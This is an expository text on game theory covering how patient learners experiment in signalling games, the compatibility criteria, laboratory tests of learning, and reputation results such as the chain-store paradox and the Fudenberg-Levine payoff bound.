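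An average life lasts 1/(1 − γ) periods, so a type-A sender sends s at least N times in an average life. The share can still be tiny, such as 0.5% when N = 50 and γ = 0.9999.

The proof uses the optimism of patient players. As β approaches 1, their index for a signal approaches the highest payoff they think it could bring. If s can bring the highest payoff in the game, a very patient newcomer sends it in each of her first N periods, however badly receivers treat her. If another signal could bring a higher payoff, she may try that one first. But she eventually gets a good estimate of her equilibrium signal's payoff, and the index of s stays above that payoff until she has tried s many times.

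Even moderately patient senders can try a signal several times in the beer-quiche game. Suppose everyone has quiche, and receivers would fight anyone who had beer. With β = 0.9 and Beta(1, 1) priors, a new strong sender starts with beer and, as in the earlier example, gives it up only after six fights. She then has quiche, finds that receivers leave her alone, and never has beer again. A new weak sender starts with quiche and is left alone, so she never tries beer. In this population every beer drinker is strong, so a receiver who fights one is making a mistake.

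### How receivers learn from rare events

Because nine senders in ten are strong, a receiver meets on average 5.4 strong beer drinkers in his life. Whether so few can change his mind depends on his prior. The In/Out game gives a simple calculation. Suppose a receiver starts from Beta(1, 9) for the chance that a high type plays In and from Beta(9, 1) for a low type. He has met m senders of each type, and h of the high types and l of the low types played In. His estimates are (1 + h)/(10 + m) and (9 + l)/(10 + m). With equally common types, the odds that a sender who plays In is high rather than low are

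(1 + h)/(9 + l).

The receiver prefers Up if the odds of a high type against a low type are above 1/2. For given numbers of sightings of each type, the number of matches, m, doesn't affect these odds. The earlier averages of 1.5 high-type and 0.5 low-type sightings give odds of 0.26, so he plays Down. Eight sightings of each type give odds of 9/17, so he plays Up.

Actual sightings also vary by chance. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, studied how much data an observer needs to be almost sure of getting such a comparison right. He watches tosses of a blue die and a red die and wants to know which is more likely to land on a certain side, though both probabilities may be extremely small. Suppose the blue die is at least as likely as the red die to land on that side. Once the expected number of times it does so passes a fixed threshold, he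 will very probably estimate its chance to be at least nearly as high as the red die's. The threshold depends on his prior and on how sure he wants to be, but not on how rare the event is.

The best earlier result, from Diaconis and Freedman in 1990, required more expected sightings for rarer events. If 100 were enough for an event with a probability of one in a thousand, that result would require 100,000 for a probability of one in a million. The new result requires 100 in both cases. Some minimum is unavoidable. An observer who starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees no such event in 1,000 tosses estimates its probability at 1/1,002, which is about a thousand times too high if the true probability is one in a million.

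Fudenberg and colleagues show that the result can fail if the observer's prior density falls to zero exponentially fast as the probability approaches zero. An observer with such a prior is so reluctant to believe that an event is very rare that the amount of data he needs grows with the square of its rarity. A receiver with this prior could keep believing that low types often play In long after he should have noticed that they almost never do. Fudenberg and He therefore exclude such priors for receivers but allow every Beta prior.

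Lemma 3 applies the result to a population whose members have different amounts of experience. Suppose type-A senders send s at least as often as type-B senders do, and at least nC times in an average life, where C is a number that does not depend on how rare s is. If lives are long enough, at least a share

1 − 1/n − ε

of receivers respond to s as if the odds of B against A were no higher than under the prior. The 1/n covers receivers who are too young. With n = 20, a receiver has enough data by the time he has lived a twentieth of an average life, and only about 5 per cent of receivers are younger than that. The ε, which can be as small as we like, covers those whose matches happened to be unrepresentative.

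### The compatibility criterion

These two lemmas, together with the earlier finding that more compatible types send a signal at least as often, imply the main result, Theorem 2, that every patiently stable pattern satisfies the *compatibility criterion*. This criterion restricts receivers' beliefs after an off-path signal s. If s is more compatible with A than with B, and some response to s would give A more than her equilibrium payoff, the odds of B against A after s must not exceed the prior odds. Receivers must choose best responses to beliefs that meet this condition.

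To prove this, we first fix a small share of receivers who may break the rule. Lemma 3 then gives the number of times A must send s, and Lemma 4 gives a level of patience, and then a lifetime, at which she sends it that often. B sends s no more often than A, so nearly all receivers learn not to raise the odds of B. Since we can make the share that breaks the rule as small as we like, it must be zero in the limit.

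The condition that A could gain from s is needed because otherwise she might hardly ever send it. If s were worse for her than some other signal no matter how receivers responded, she would never try it. Receivers would then have nothing to learn from, and their beliefs would depend on their priors.

In the beer-quiche game, beer is more compatible with the strong type, who gets 2 if everyone has quiche and could get 3 from beer. The criterion therefore applies, and receivers who see beer can put the odds that the sender is weak rather than strong at no more than 1 to 9. Receivers then leave beer drinkers alone, and strong senders switch to beer, so the equilibrium in which everyone has quiche is not patiently stable. A patiently stable outcome always exists and must be a Nash equilibrium, so the only patiently stable outcome in this game is that everyone has beer.

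The outcome in which both types play Out fails in the same way if half of all senders are high types. Playing In could give a high type 2 instead of 0, so a receiver who sees In must believe the sender is at least as likely to be a high type as a low type, and he plays Up.

### Types who could never gain

The compatibility criterion does not require receivers to rule out any type. This matters in a modified beer-quiche game that Fudenberg and He describe, in which the receiver gains much more from fighting a weak beer drinker. Suppose he gets 10 from it instead of 1. If a beer drinker is weak with probability 0.1, fighting gives him 1 on average and leaving her alone gives him 0.9. He therefore does better by fighting beer drinkers when he holds his prior belief, which the criterion always allows, so the equilibrium in which everyone has quiche satisfies the criterion.

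This equilibrium is still strange, because a weak sender gets 3 from quiche and could get at most 2 from beer. Theorem 3 rules it out. Under this theorem, a patiently stable equilibrium satisfies the *strong compatibility criterion* if receivers have a single strictly best response to every signal that senders normally send. The criterion includes the limits on the odds. It also requires receivers, after an off-path signal, to give probability zero to any type whose best possible payoff from that signal is below her equilibrium payoff, unless this is true of every type.

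A weak newcomer does not know that quiche will give her a payoff of 3, so she might try beer if her first few receivers fought her. Fudenberg and He prove that this is very rare. When lives are long, only a small share of receivers, at most a constant times 1 − γ, respond wrongly to quiche. They are mostly the young and those with unrepresentative experience. The share of weak senders who have beer on a given day is therefore also at most a constant times 1 − γ. By Lemma 4, the share of strong senders who have beer is at least N(1 − γ), and N grows without limit as patience increases. The ratio of strong to weak beer drinkers therefore also grows without limit, and receivers conclude that a beer drinker is strong.

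With the payoff of 10, in the only other Nash equilibrium, strong senders always have beer and weak ones do so 90 per cent of the time. Receivers fight everyone who has quiche and half of those who have beer. A patiently stable outcome exists, so it must be this one. Senders use both signals, so neither is off-path and neither criterion excludes anything.

Theorem 3 does not cover equilibria in which receivers mix their responses to a signal that senders normally send. A sender can then get a long run of bad responses by chance. If receivers fight half the time, the probability of ten fights in a row is about 1 in 1,000, however long people live. After such a run, she could switch to a signal that can never give her more than her equilibrium payoff, so the upper limit on how often she tries that signal no longer holds. Fudenberg and He have neither a proof nor a counterexample for these equilibria.

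### Comparison with the older tests

The table applies the Intuitive Criterion, D1 and the two new criteria to the examples.

| Equilibrium | Intuitive Criterion | D1 | Compatibility | Strong compatibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both Out, half of senders high | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Both Out, one in five high | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| All quiche, original game | fails | fails | fails | fails |
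| All quiche, modified game | fails | fails | passes | fails |

The Intuitive Criterion and the compatibility criterion each reject an equilibrium that the other accepts, so neither is stronger. The strong compatibility criterion rejects every equilibrium that the Intuitive Criterion rejects, as well as some others.

D1 is at least as strict as the compatibility criterion. Suppose s is more compatible with A than with B, and that receivers respond to s in a way that makes B willing to switch to it from her equilibrium signal. If receivers answer all other signals as they do in equilibrium, s is one of B's best signals. It is then A's only best signal, by the definition of compatibility, so A strictly gains from sending it. Since this holds for any such response, D1 requires receivers to give B probability zero after s, whereas the compatibility criterion only stops them from raising B's odds.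 Fudenberg and He's theorems about learning therefore justify part of D1's restriction, but not all of it.

The theorems give necessary but not sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to be patiently stable. In a companion paper, Fudenberg and He also found sufficient conditions, but some equilibria meet only the necessary ones, so whether they are stable remains unknown. When one sender in five is a high type, "both Out" passes both new criteria. Receivers who have learned how senders behave would abandon it if high types tried In more than twice as often as low types, but the general result guarantees only that high types try In at least as often.

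## How far the learning result reaches

Fudenberg and He's theorems apply to senders who know nothing about receivers' payoffs, cannot talk, follow the Gittins index and keep the same type for life. If one of these assumptions changes, senders may try different signals, and receivers may learn something different as a result.

### Senders who know what receivers want

A patient sender in the baseline model may try a signal in the hope of a response that no belief would make optimal for the receiver. In *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, Fudenberg and He rule this out by assuming that players know each other's payoffs, so senders give such responses probability zero. Type compatibility then has to hold only against receivers who never use these responses, which is easier to satisfy and so ranks more pairs of types.

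The first example is a variant of the beer-quiche game in which nine senders in ten are strong and Out pays 0. After In, the receiver's best response is Up if the sender is probably strong and Down if she is probably weak. A third response, X, is never optimal for him. In gives the sender these payoffs:

| | Up | Down | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Weak | 1 | −1 | 3 |

If senders think X is possible, In is not more compatible with the strong type. Against a receiver who plays Down with probability 2/3 and X otherwise, In is worth −1/3 to a strong sender and 1/3 to a weak one. Senders who know the receiver's payoffs expect only Up or Down. A strong sender wants to play In if the probability of Up is above 1/3, and a weak one only if it is above 1/2. This makes In more compatible with the strong type, so a receiver who sees In must believe the sender is strong with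 probability at least 0.9. He plays Up, so the equilibrium in which both types play Out fails.

Without this knowledge, weak senders may experiment more than strong ones. Suppose new senders hold beliefs equivalent to having seen one Up, five Downs and one X, while receivers in fact always play Down. Playing In today has an expected payoff of −2/7 for a strong sender and −1/7 for a weak one. A weak sender thinks Up and X are equally likely, so her index would be the same if Up paid 3 and X paid 1. Those payoffs are at least as good as the strong sender's after every response, so her index is at least as high. At some levels of patience, only weak senders try In. This reversal does not prove that the Out equilibrium survives, because strong senders are nine times as common. Receivers would keep playing Down only if each weak sender tried In more than nine times as often as each strong one.

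Knowing the payoffs can also enlarge the set of stable outcomes. In the second example, two equally common types choose between signals L and R. In equilibrium both send L and get 2. The payoffs after R, with the sender's first, are:

| After R | Response a | Response b | Response c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First type | 5, −1 | −3, 2 | −4, 0 |
| Second type | −2, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Response a is never optimal for the receiver. Patient senders of the first type who don't know this try R many times, hoping to get 5. Senders of the second type could get at most 1 from R, so they hardly ever try it. Receivers learn that R comes from the first type and choose b. If senders know the receivers' payoffs, neither type has any reason to try R. Receivers then rely only on their priors, and either b or c can be patiently stable, though the two outcomes differ only in the response to a signal that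 nobody sends.

The same paper gives a sufficient condition for patient stability. Learning can produce an equilibrium's pattern of play if every player strictly prefers her equilibrium choice and every type would do strictly worse by sending any signal that goes unsent in equilibrium. The second requirement must hold for every response to that signal that is optimal under some belief consistent with the compatibility rankings.

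In one example, workers of high and low ability are equally common and choose between no higher education, college and a PhD. A low, medium or high wage is worth 0, 6 or 9 to them. Both types enjoy college, which adds 2 to a high type's payoff and 1 to a low type's. A PhD lowers their payoffs by 2 and 4 respectively. If everyone goes to college for a medium wage, high types get 8 and low types get 7. A PhD would give them at most 7 and 5. Going without higher education is more compatible with the low type, so employers would pay workers who did so at most a medium wage, worth 6. This equilibrium therefore meets the sufficient condition.

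In another equilibrium, everyone gets a PhD for a medium wage because employers pay low wages for anything less. This equilibrium meets the necessary condition for stability. It fails the sufficient one because employers could also justify a medium wage for workers without higher education, which would tempt low types, who get only 2 from a PhD. Whether learning can lead to this equilibrium is unknown. Divine equilibrium lies between the two conditions, since every divine equilibrium meets the necessary one, and every equilibrium that meets the sufficient one has the same observed play as some divine equilibrium.

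### Senders who can talk

Clark and Fudenberg's *Justified Communication Equilibrium* (2021) lets the sender add a costless message about her type, so senders actually make the speeches that Cho and Kreps only imagined. New receivers believe a plausible claim until experience contradicts it. Senders play many more times than receivers, so each receiver sees few experiments and his initial trust matters. Roughly, Clark and Fudenberg show that in any stable outcome of learning, receivers must respond to an unexpected signal as if it came from a type with the strongest reason to send it.

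It coincides with D1 when all types rank the receiver's responses the same way, as in the In/Out game. "Both Out" therefore fails even if only one sender in five is a high type, although it passes both of Fudenberg and He's criteria in that case. A high type can play In and say that she is a high type, and a trusting receiver responds with Up. Low types would like to claim this too, so the types do not separate fully. In the only other Nash equilibrium, high types always play In, low types play In half the time, and receivers respond with Up three times in four.

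The result depends on new receivers trusting messages. If they ignored them, senders would be in the same position as in the game without talk. In some games, justified communication equilibrium is more permissive than the older tests because stable play need not be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, just as in the model without talk.

### Simpler rules and other players

The compatibility ranking also holds for senders who judge each signal by a quantile of their belief (a Bayesian upper confidence bound), so it does not depend on the Gittins index. *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) extends this rule to games with several opponents. The agent adds up a quantile for each opponent, which is easier than finding the quantile of the total. The quantile may change with the number of trials. Besides the earlier conditions, the ranking in these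 games requires payoffs to be a sum of separate contributions from each opponent.

Under a stronger form of compatibility, the ranking also holds for weighted fictitious play. An agent who uses this rule expects opponents to act as they did in the past, giving more weight to recent observations. The rule resembles the behaviour of Hudja and Woods's subjects, who reacted strongly to the last draw. But such an agent considers only today's expected payoff and places no value on information. The more compatible type tries a signal at least as often as the other, but it is possible that neither type ever tries it, which leaves receivers with nothing to learn from.

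Fudenberg and He also extend the ranking from types of one sender to separate players. An option is more compatible with player i than a corresponding option is with player j if i's option is strictly best for i whenever j's option is at least weakly best for j, given the same behavior by everyone else. This must hold whatever i and j do to each other.

In one example, a food critic and an ordinary diner each decide whether to visit a restaurant or stay at home for a payoff of 0. The restaurant chooses its ingredients without knowing who will come. The two customers have the same liking for good food and the same dislike of bad food, and each loses 0.5 if the other is there too. The critic gets an extra 1 for writing a review. Visiting is therefore more compatible with the critic than with the diner, because she gains at least 0.5 more from it, even if her visit is crowded and the diner's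 is not.

In one Nash equilibrium, the critic and the diner both stay at home because the restaurant buys bad ingredients. The restaurant earns 2 per customer from bad food and 1 from good food, but the critic's review adds 2.5 if the food is good and subtracts 2.5 if it is bad. Good ingredients therefore earn it 4 more if only the critic comes and 1 less if only the diner comes. If customers visit only rarely, to experiment, the restaurant prefers good ingredients when the critic comes more than a quarter as often as the diner. The critic comes at least as often as the diner, so this equilibrium fails.

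The second example is a market with two players on each side, one with a cost of 14 per link and the other with a cost of 19. An active player forms a link with every active player on the other side, and each link pays her the partner's quality minus her own cost. Being active is more compatible with the low-cost player. Suppose low-cost players have a quality of 30 and high-cost players a quality of 10. If nobody is normally active, a link formed in an experiment is at least as likely to be with a low-cost partner as with a high-cost one. The partner's average quality is then at least 20, which exceeds even the higher cost, so the equilibrium without links fails. If the qualities are swapped, most experimenters may have a quality of only 10, and the equilibrium survives. Standard refinements, including strategic stability, give the same answer in both versions.

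These results for the index and the quantile rule require that trying an option reveals how the relevant opponents respond to it and nothing about the other options. The restaurant game would violate this condition if a customer who stayed at home could find out how good the food was. Fudenberg and He use the ranking to restrict the mistakes, or "trembles", that define a new equilibrium concept. They prove that agents' experiments follow the same ranking, but not that long-run play in such games must satisfy the new concept.

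### Learning by gradient methods

An agent who uses a gradient method shifts some probability in each round towards the choices that currently have higher payoffs, without forming beliefs about her opponents. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) prove that an equilibrium in which every signal is sent is locally stable, in the sense used to analyse these methods, if and only if it is strict, meaning that any other choice would make the player worse off. Two standard families of gradient methods, online mirror descent and dual averaging, converge to such a strict equilibrium from any starting point close enough to it.

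The proof gives a distance from equilibrium within which play is guaranteed to converge. In one example game, two equally common types each get 1.5 for sending their own signal and 1 more if the receiver guesses their type, while the receiver gets 1 for a correct guess. In the strict equilibrium, each type sends her own signal and the receiver guesses correctly. Each type could send the wrong signal, and the receiver could guess wrong after either signal. The guarantee applies if the probabilities of these four mistakes add up to less than 1/16. This is only a lower bound on the distance from which play converges, and in simulations of this kind of game all four algorithms also converged from random starting points.

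The theorem assumes that every signal is sent, so it does not cover "both Out" or the all-quiche equilibrium. The simulations do include games with unsent signals, but their results show no sign of the selection that patient experimentation produces. In a version of Spence's market with both a pooling and a separating equilibrium, every algorithm reached one or the other, depending on the starting point. Three of the four algorithms use the exact expected payoff of every signal, including those the sender is not using, so she never has to try a signal to learn its payoff.

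Mixed equilibria were harder to reach. In a small game modelled on Kreps and Wilson's, three algorithms never reached the equilibrium in 50 runs from random starting points. Optimistic mirror ascent, which adds a look-ahead step, reached it in all 50.

### Experiments that reach the next player too rarely

A sender in a signalling game can try any signal in any period, but in longer games a player may get to move only when an earlier player experiments. Fudenberg and He describe a case from Fudenberg and Levine's *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006), in which three players move in turn and each can end the game by dropping out or continue it by passing. Player 3 would pass, so player 2 would do better to pass too. But player 2 believes that player 3 would drop out, so she drops out whenever she gets to move, and player 1 normally drops out before player 2 can move.

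Suppose player 1 passes only to experiment, and does so in 20 periods of a life that averages 10,000 periods. Player 2 then moves about once in 500 periods. With δ = 0.99, a payoff at her next move has an average weight of only 0.16 relative to a payoff today. If lives are ten times longer and player 1 still passes only 20 times, the weight falls to 0.02. Player 2 therefore gains little from what she could learn by passing, because she will rarely have a chance to act on it. If she is pessimistic enough about player 3, she never passes and so never corrects her mistaken belief.

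Backward induction would rule this out, since it starts from player 3's choice and has player 2 respond to it correctly. Patient learning does not guarantee that response, because patient stability takes the limit of long lives before the limit as δ approaches 1. As lives lengthen with δ fixed, player 1's experiments become so rare that player 2 behaves impatiently, however close δ is to 1.

Fudenberg and Levine illustrate the point with the code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to jump into a river and was judged guilty if he drowned. If people believed instead that lightning strikes criminals, anyone who committed a crime would soon learn that it does not. The belief about the river concerns what happens after a crime and an accusation, which few people ever get to test. False beliefs can therefore last longer when they concern events two or more steps away from normal behaviour.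 In a signalling game, the response to an unsent signal is only one step away.

### When a sender's type changes

If the sender randomly draws a new type each period, her problem becomes a restless bandit, which the Gittins index does not solve in general. Fudenberg and He's comparison of two types is also no longer justified, because the same person experiments as both types and carries over what she learns as one to the other.

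In the In/Out game, suppose senders hold the same belief as before, with probability 0.1 that receivers always play Up and 0.9 that they always play Down. With fixed types, high types try In if the effective discount factor β is above 0.89, and low types if it is above 0.96. If instead a sender is equally likely to be either type in each period, one who discovers that receivers play Up can expect an average of 1.5 a period from In, since it gives a high type 2 and a low type 1. A sender who is currently a high type then tries In only if β is above 0.91, because she will be a low type half the time in future.

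A sender who is currently a low type never makes the first trial, however patient she is. Making it now lowers her payoff by 1 more than it would if she were a high type, whereas waiting until she next becomes a high type lowers her expected discounted payoff by at most 0.3. In this example, then, changing types separate senders who experiment from those who don't more sharply than fixed types do.

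### Fixed and changing types in the laboratory

Fudenberg and Vespa (2019), in *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, compared the two arrangements using 300 students in signalling sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara. A sender was Red or Blue with equal probability. Out paid both players 15 dollars. After In, the receiver's choice of a square or a triangle determined the payoffs, with the sender's first:

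| After In | Square | Triangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 20, 20 | 16, 16 |
| Blue | 18, 16 | 5, 18 |

Red senders should always play In. Receivers should then choose the square, which is better for them if a sender who plays In is Red with probability above 1/3. Blue senders should play In if they think receivers will choose the square with probability above 10/13, so in the only Nash equilibrium everyone plays In. But if types are fixed, a Blue sender who always plays Out may never learn how receivers respond to In. If types change, a sender sees those responses whenever she is Red and plays In.

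Each session had 120 periods with random, anonymous partners, and students knew only their own payoffs. The main comparison was between 45 Blue senders with fixed types and 45 senders whose types changed. The table covers the last 20 periods.

| | Fixed types | Changing types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red senders who always played In | 100% | 100% |
| Blue senders who always played In | 40% | 62% |
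| Blue senders who always played Out | 49% | 33% |
| Receivers' choices that were squares | 95% | 97% |

The percentages for changing types describe senders' choices in periods when they were Red or Blue. Fudenberg and Vespa added 19 more senders with changing types, who had been shown the payoff calculations, and then estimated that fixed types reduced how often Blue senders chose In by 18 percentage points.

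The amount of information senders collected supports the learning explanation. From period 61 onwards, students could fix their choices for the rest of the session. By then, Blue senders with fixed types who settled on Out had seen a median of 1.5 responses, compared with 51 for those who settled on In. Early experience may also have misled the senders who settled on Out. In the first 20 periods, receivers chose the square only 80 per cent of the time, which made In worth 15.5 dollars to a Blue sender, barely more than Out. By the end, In was worth 17.4 dollars. Students who assumed that receivers' behaviour was constant, as the theory's agents correctly do, would therefore have been wrong.

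A third of the senders with changing types still played Out when Blue, which learning theory does not predict for players who care only about their average payoff. Difficulty with the arithmetic is an unlikely reason, since the 19 senders who saw the calculations behaved much like the others. Risk aversion is more plausible. Senders who settled on Out had seen an average of 41 responses, six of them triangles. Based on those responses, In had an expected payoff of about 16 dollars, with some risk of paying only 5, while Out always paid 15.

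The experiment tests whether wrong beliefs can last when a player's own choices keep her from correcting them, but it doesn't test the rest of Fudenberg and He's argument. Red senders always play In, so receivers never have to interpret a signal sent only as an experiment, and the compatibility criterion has nothing to exclude. Fudenberg and Vespa also did not measure beliefs, so they cannot tell whether Blue senders who avoided In were pessimistic or impatient.

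The students also had little money at stake when they decided whether to experiment, because they were paid for only one randomly chosen period. For a risk-neutral Blue sender who thought every frequency of squares equally likely, playing In until the first triangle would have raised her expected payment by about 3 cents. Even free and perfect information about receivers would have been worth only 35 cents to her. Fudenberg and Vespa report that Fudenberg and He tested the ranking more directly. In that laboratory test, the relative rates of experimentation across roles followed the order that Bayesian learning predicts.

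## Reputation by imitating a committed type

The students in Fudenberg and Vespa's experiment met random, anonymous partners, so a sender had nothing to gain from a receiver's opinion of her. If later partners can see her record, she may take a loss to impress them, as Bea did with her lamps. The theory of this behaviour began with a puzzle about a chain store.

### The chain-store game

A chain-store owner has shops in 100 towns. In each town in turn, a different rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If he stays out, he gets 0 and she gets 2. If he enters, she can fight a price war, which costs each of them 1, or accommodate him, which gives him 1 and her 0. Every rival knows what happened in the earlier towns. The owner does not discount later payoffs, so she wants the highest total payoff across all the towns.

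All 100 rivals enter and she earns nothing, even though it seems obvious that she should fight the first few, since each one she frightens off is worth 2 to her and a fight costs only 1. In the last town she has nobody left to deter, so she accommodates, and the last rival enters. A fight in town 99 cannot change that, so she accommodates there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier town.

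Selten published the chain-store paradox in 1978. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) imagines an owner with stores in 1,000 towns who has fought each of the first 100 rivals to enter. Backward induction still implies that the next rival should enter, although the same reasoning has just failed 100 times.

Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, resolved the puzzle in 1982 by adding a little doubt about the owner. Suppose rivals think there is a 1 per cent chance that she is tough, meaning that she fights every entrant whatever the consequences. We can again work backwards from the last town:

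- In town 100 an ordinary owner accommodates. The rival gains 1 if she is ordinary and loses 1 if she is tough, so he stays out if he thinks she is tough with probability above 1/2.
- In town 99 an ordinary owner can't always accommodate in equilibrium, because a fight would then prove that she was tough and she would want to fight. If the rivals' belief is below 1/2, she can't always fight either, because a fight would then prove nothing. She fights just often enough that a fight raises the belief to 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fight is then twice the rival's belief, so he stays out if that belief is above 1/4.
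- The cut-off is 1/8 in town 98, 1/16 in town 97, and so on.

In town 94 the cut-off is 1/128, or 0.8 per cent, which is below the rivals' prior of 1 per cent. The first 94 rivals therefore stay out, and the owner earns 188 instead of nothing. In town 95 the chance of a fight is only 32 per cent, so the rival enters. With 1,000 towns, the first 994 rivals would stay out, because the number who might enter depends on the prior and the payoffs, not on the number of towns.

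The owner doesn't fight anyone in the first 94 towns, so the rivals still think there is only a 1 per cent chance that she is tough. They stay out because they know that even an ordinary owner would probably fight. If she accommodated one rival, the others would learn that she was ordinary.

### At most six refusals

Fudenberg and Levine found in 1989 that they could bound a patient player's payoff without solving for equilibrium behaviour. Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, explain the idea with the product-choice game. Each week, a seller chooses high or low effort and a new customer decides whether to buy her custom product. High effort earns her 2 if he buys and 0 if he refuses, while low effort earns her 3 if he buys and 1 if he refuses. He buys if the probability of high effort is at least one half.

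Suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the seller is a commitment type who always works hard. An ordinary seller can imitate this type by working hard every week. Let μ be the customers' current probability that she is committed, and let h be the probability they give to high effort this week, from either type. A committed seller is certain to work hard, so after a week of high effort Bayes' rule changes μ to

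μ / h.

Since h is at most 1, the probability never falls. A customer refuses only if h is below 1/2, and then the probability more than doubles. It starts at 1 per cent and is above 2 per cent after one refusal, above 32 per cent after five and above 64 per cent after six. A seventh refusal is impossible, because a customer who gives the committed type a probability above 64 per cent must expect high effort with at least that probability.

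The seller does worst if all the refusals come at the start, when discounting reduces their weight least. She then earns 0 for six weeks and 2 a week afterwards, for a discounted average of 2δ⁶. Her payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least this high, because she could always imitate the committed type. The table gives the guaranteed average for this prior and two others.

| Prior on the committed type | Most refusals | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
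| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

The seller can always get 1 a week from low effort, so a guarantee of 0.27 is worthless and one of 1.06 is barely an improvement. But at δ = 0.99, even a one-in-a-million probability that she is the committed type ensures that she averages at least 1.65 a week in every equilibrium.

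Wolitzky points out that imitation convinces customers that the seller will work hard, but not necessarily that she is committed. If they expect an ordinary seller to work hard too, they learn nothing about her type from a good week, but they buy anyway. In one equilibrium, both types work hard every week, and after a thousand weeks customers still think there is a 1 per cent chance that she is committed.

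### The Stackelberg payoff

A player's *Stackelberg payoff* is the most she could earn by publicly committing to an action before the others respond. The seller would get 2 by committing to high effort and 1 by committing to low effort, so her Stackelberg payoff is 2. The owner of the chain store also has a Stackelberg payoff of 2, which she would get by committing to fight.

Fudenberg and Levine's theorem covers any finite game that a long-run player repeats against a series of short-run players who can see her past actions. If the short-run players assign positive probability to a type who always plays the Stackelberg action, a patient enough long-run player gets approximately her Stackelberg payoff or more in every Nash equilibrium. In the product-choice game, a patient seller could average anything from 1 to 2 if buyers had no doubt about her type. Li and Pei (2020) point out in *Equilibrium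 Behaviors in Repeated Games* that this doubt therefore selects the equilibria that are best for her.

The seller could do even better by committing to a random choice. If she worked hard slightly more than half the time, customers would still buy, and she would average almost 2.5. Mailath and Samuelson consider a type who works hard two-thirds of the time, which would earn her an average of 2.33. If customers think this type is possible, a very patient seller can secure nearly that much by imitating it. She needs more patience than she would to imitate the type who always works hard, because customers take longer to distinguish a seller who works hard two-thirds of the time from one who does so half the time.

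### Who chooses the types

An obvious objection is that the theory predicts very little, because the result depends on which commitment type the theorist chooses. A small chance that the chain-store owner always accommodates, for example, would change nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that in a long but finite game between long-run players, a small chance that each is committed to a suitably chosen strategy can support almost any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a one-shot Nash equilibrium.

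Fudenberg and Levine's bound avoids most of this problem, because it depends on the probability of only one type. Customers may also believe in sellers who always shirk or who work hard every other week, and they will still refuse at most six times. The game's payoffs determine which type matters, since it is the one the seller would most like customers to take her for. This type doesn't have to be irrational. Mailath and Samuelson note that she could have different payoffs, such as 1 for high effort and 0 for low effort whatever the customers do. A seller who cared only about her craft would have payoffs like these.

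Customers must still consider the committed type possible, and if they think it very unlikely, the seller needs more patience. The extra patience is modest, however, because reducing the prior from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only 13 refusals. The reply to the objection is therefore convincing when the seller faces a series of short-run customers, but much weaker when the opponent is patient too.

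### When customers see only reviews

In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to players who cannot see the long-run player's action. Suppose customers see only one review a week, which is good with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. A seller who works hard will sometimes get a bad review, which lowers her reputation, so counting how often her reputation doubles no longer works. Mailath and Samuelson give a short proof, due to Gossner, that adds up the customers' forecasting errors instead.

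The proof measures these errors by *relative entropy*. If an outcome x has true probability p(x) and customers give it probability q(x), the relative entropy is

the sum over all outcomes x of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise.

Suppose the seller works hard every week. Customers give the committed type a prior of 1 per cent, so the true probability of any sequence of reviews is at most 100 times the probability they give it. The relative entropy of their forecast for the whole sequence is therefore at most log 100 = 4.61, however long the sequence is. This total is the sum of the expected weekly errors, so customers can't make large errors very often.

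If customers can see effort, a customer who refuses believes the probability of high effort is at most 1/2, so his error is at least log 2 = 0.69. Since the errors can total at most 4.61, there are again at most six refusals. If customers see only reviews, a customer who refuses expects a good review with probability at most 1/2, when the true probability is 2/3. His error is then at least 0.057, so the seller may face up to 81 refusals on average. Each refusal lowers her discounted average payoff by at most 2(1 − δ). This guarantees her 1.84 at δ = 0.999 but only 0.37 at δ = 0.99, which is too low to be useful to her.

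Although noise weakens the guarantee, it can make a reputation more valuable. Mailath and Samuelson report that if customers' choices are public and there is no committed type, these reviews are too noisy to support any high effort. In the only outcome of sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept than Nash equilibrium, the seller shirks every week and gets 1, however patient she is. With a committed type, a patient enough seller gets nearly 2. The guarantee can fail, however, if customers' refusal prevents anyone from observing her effort.

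### Why reputations fade

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that under noisy observation an ordinary seller eventually loses her reputation. Their theorem applies when every review is possible whatever she does, the reviews are informative about her effort, and she would prefer to shirk if customers were sure to buy. The customers' probability that she is committed then tends to zero. The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

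- If customers never rule out the committed type, the reviews must have stopped distinguishing her from an ordinary seller. Customers must therefore expect an ordinary seller to work hard as well.
- They then keep buying for a long time, whatever the next few reviews are.
- The seller eventually works out that they will do so.
- She can now earn 3 instead of 2 by shirking, with no penalty for a long time. So she shirks, although customers were supposed to be right to expect high effort.

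This doesn't contradict the payoff bound, which concerns the seller's average payoff as seen from the first week. For any given δ below 1, the distant future hardly affects that average. In the example with reviews, Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium in which a patient seller averages more than 1.75, although play almost certainly settles permanently into low effort and refusals. A new seller deciding whether to invest in a reputation can ignore such a distant outcome, but it matters to an economist who studies a firm of unknown age or cares about its later customers.

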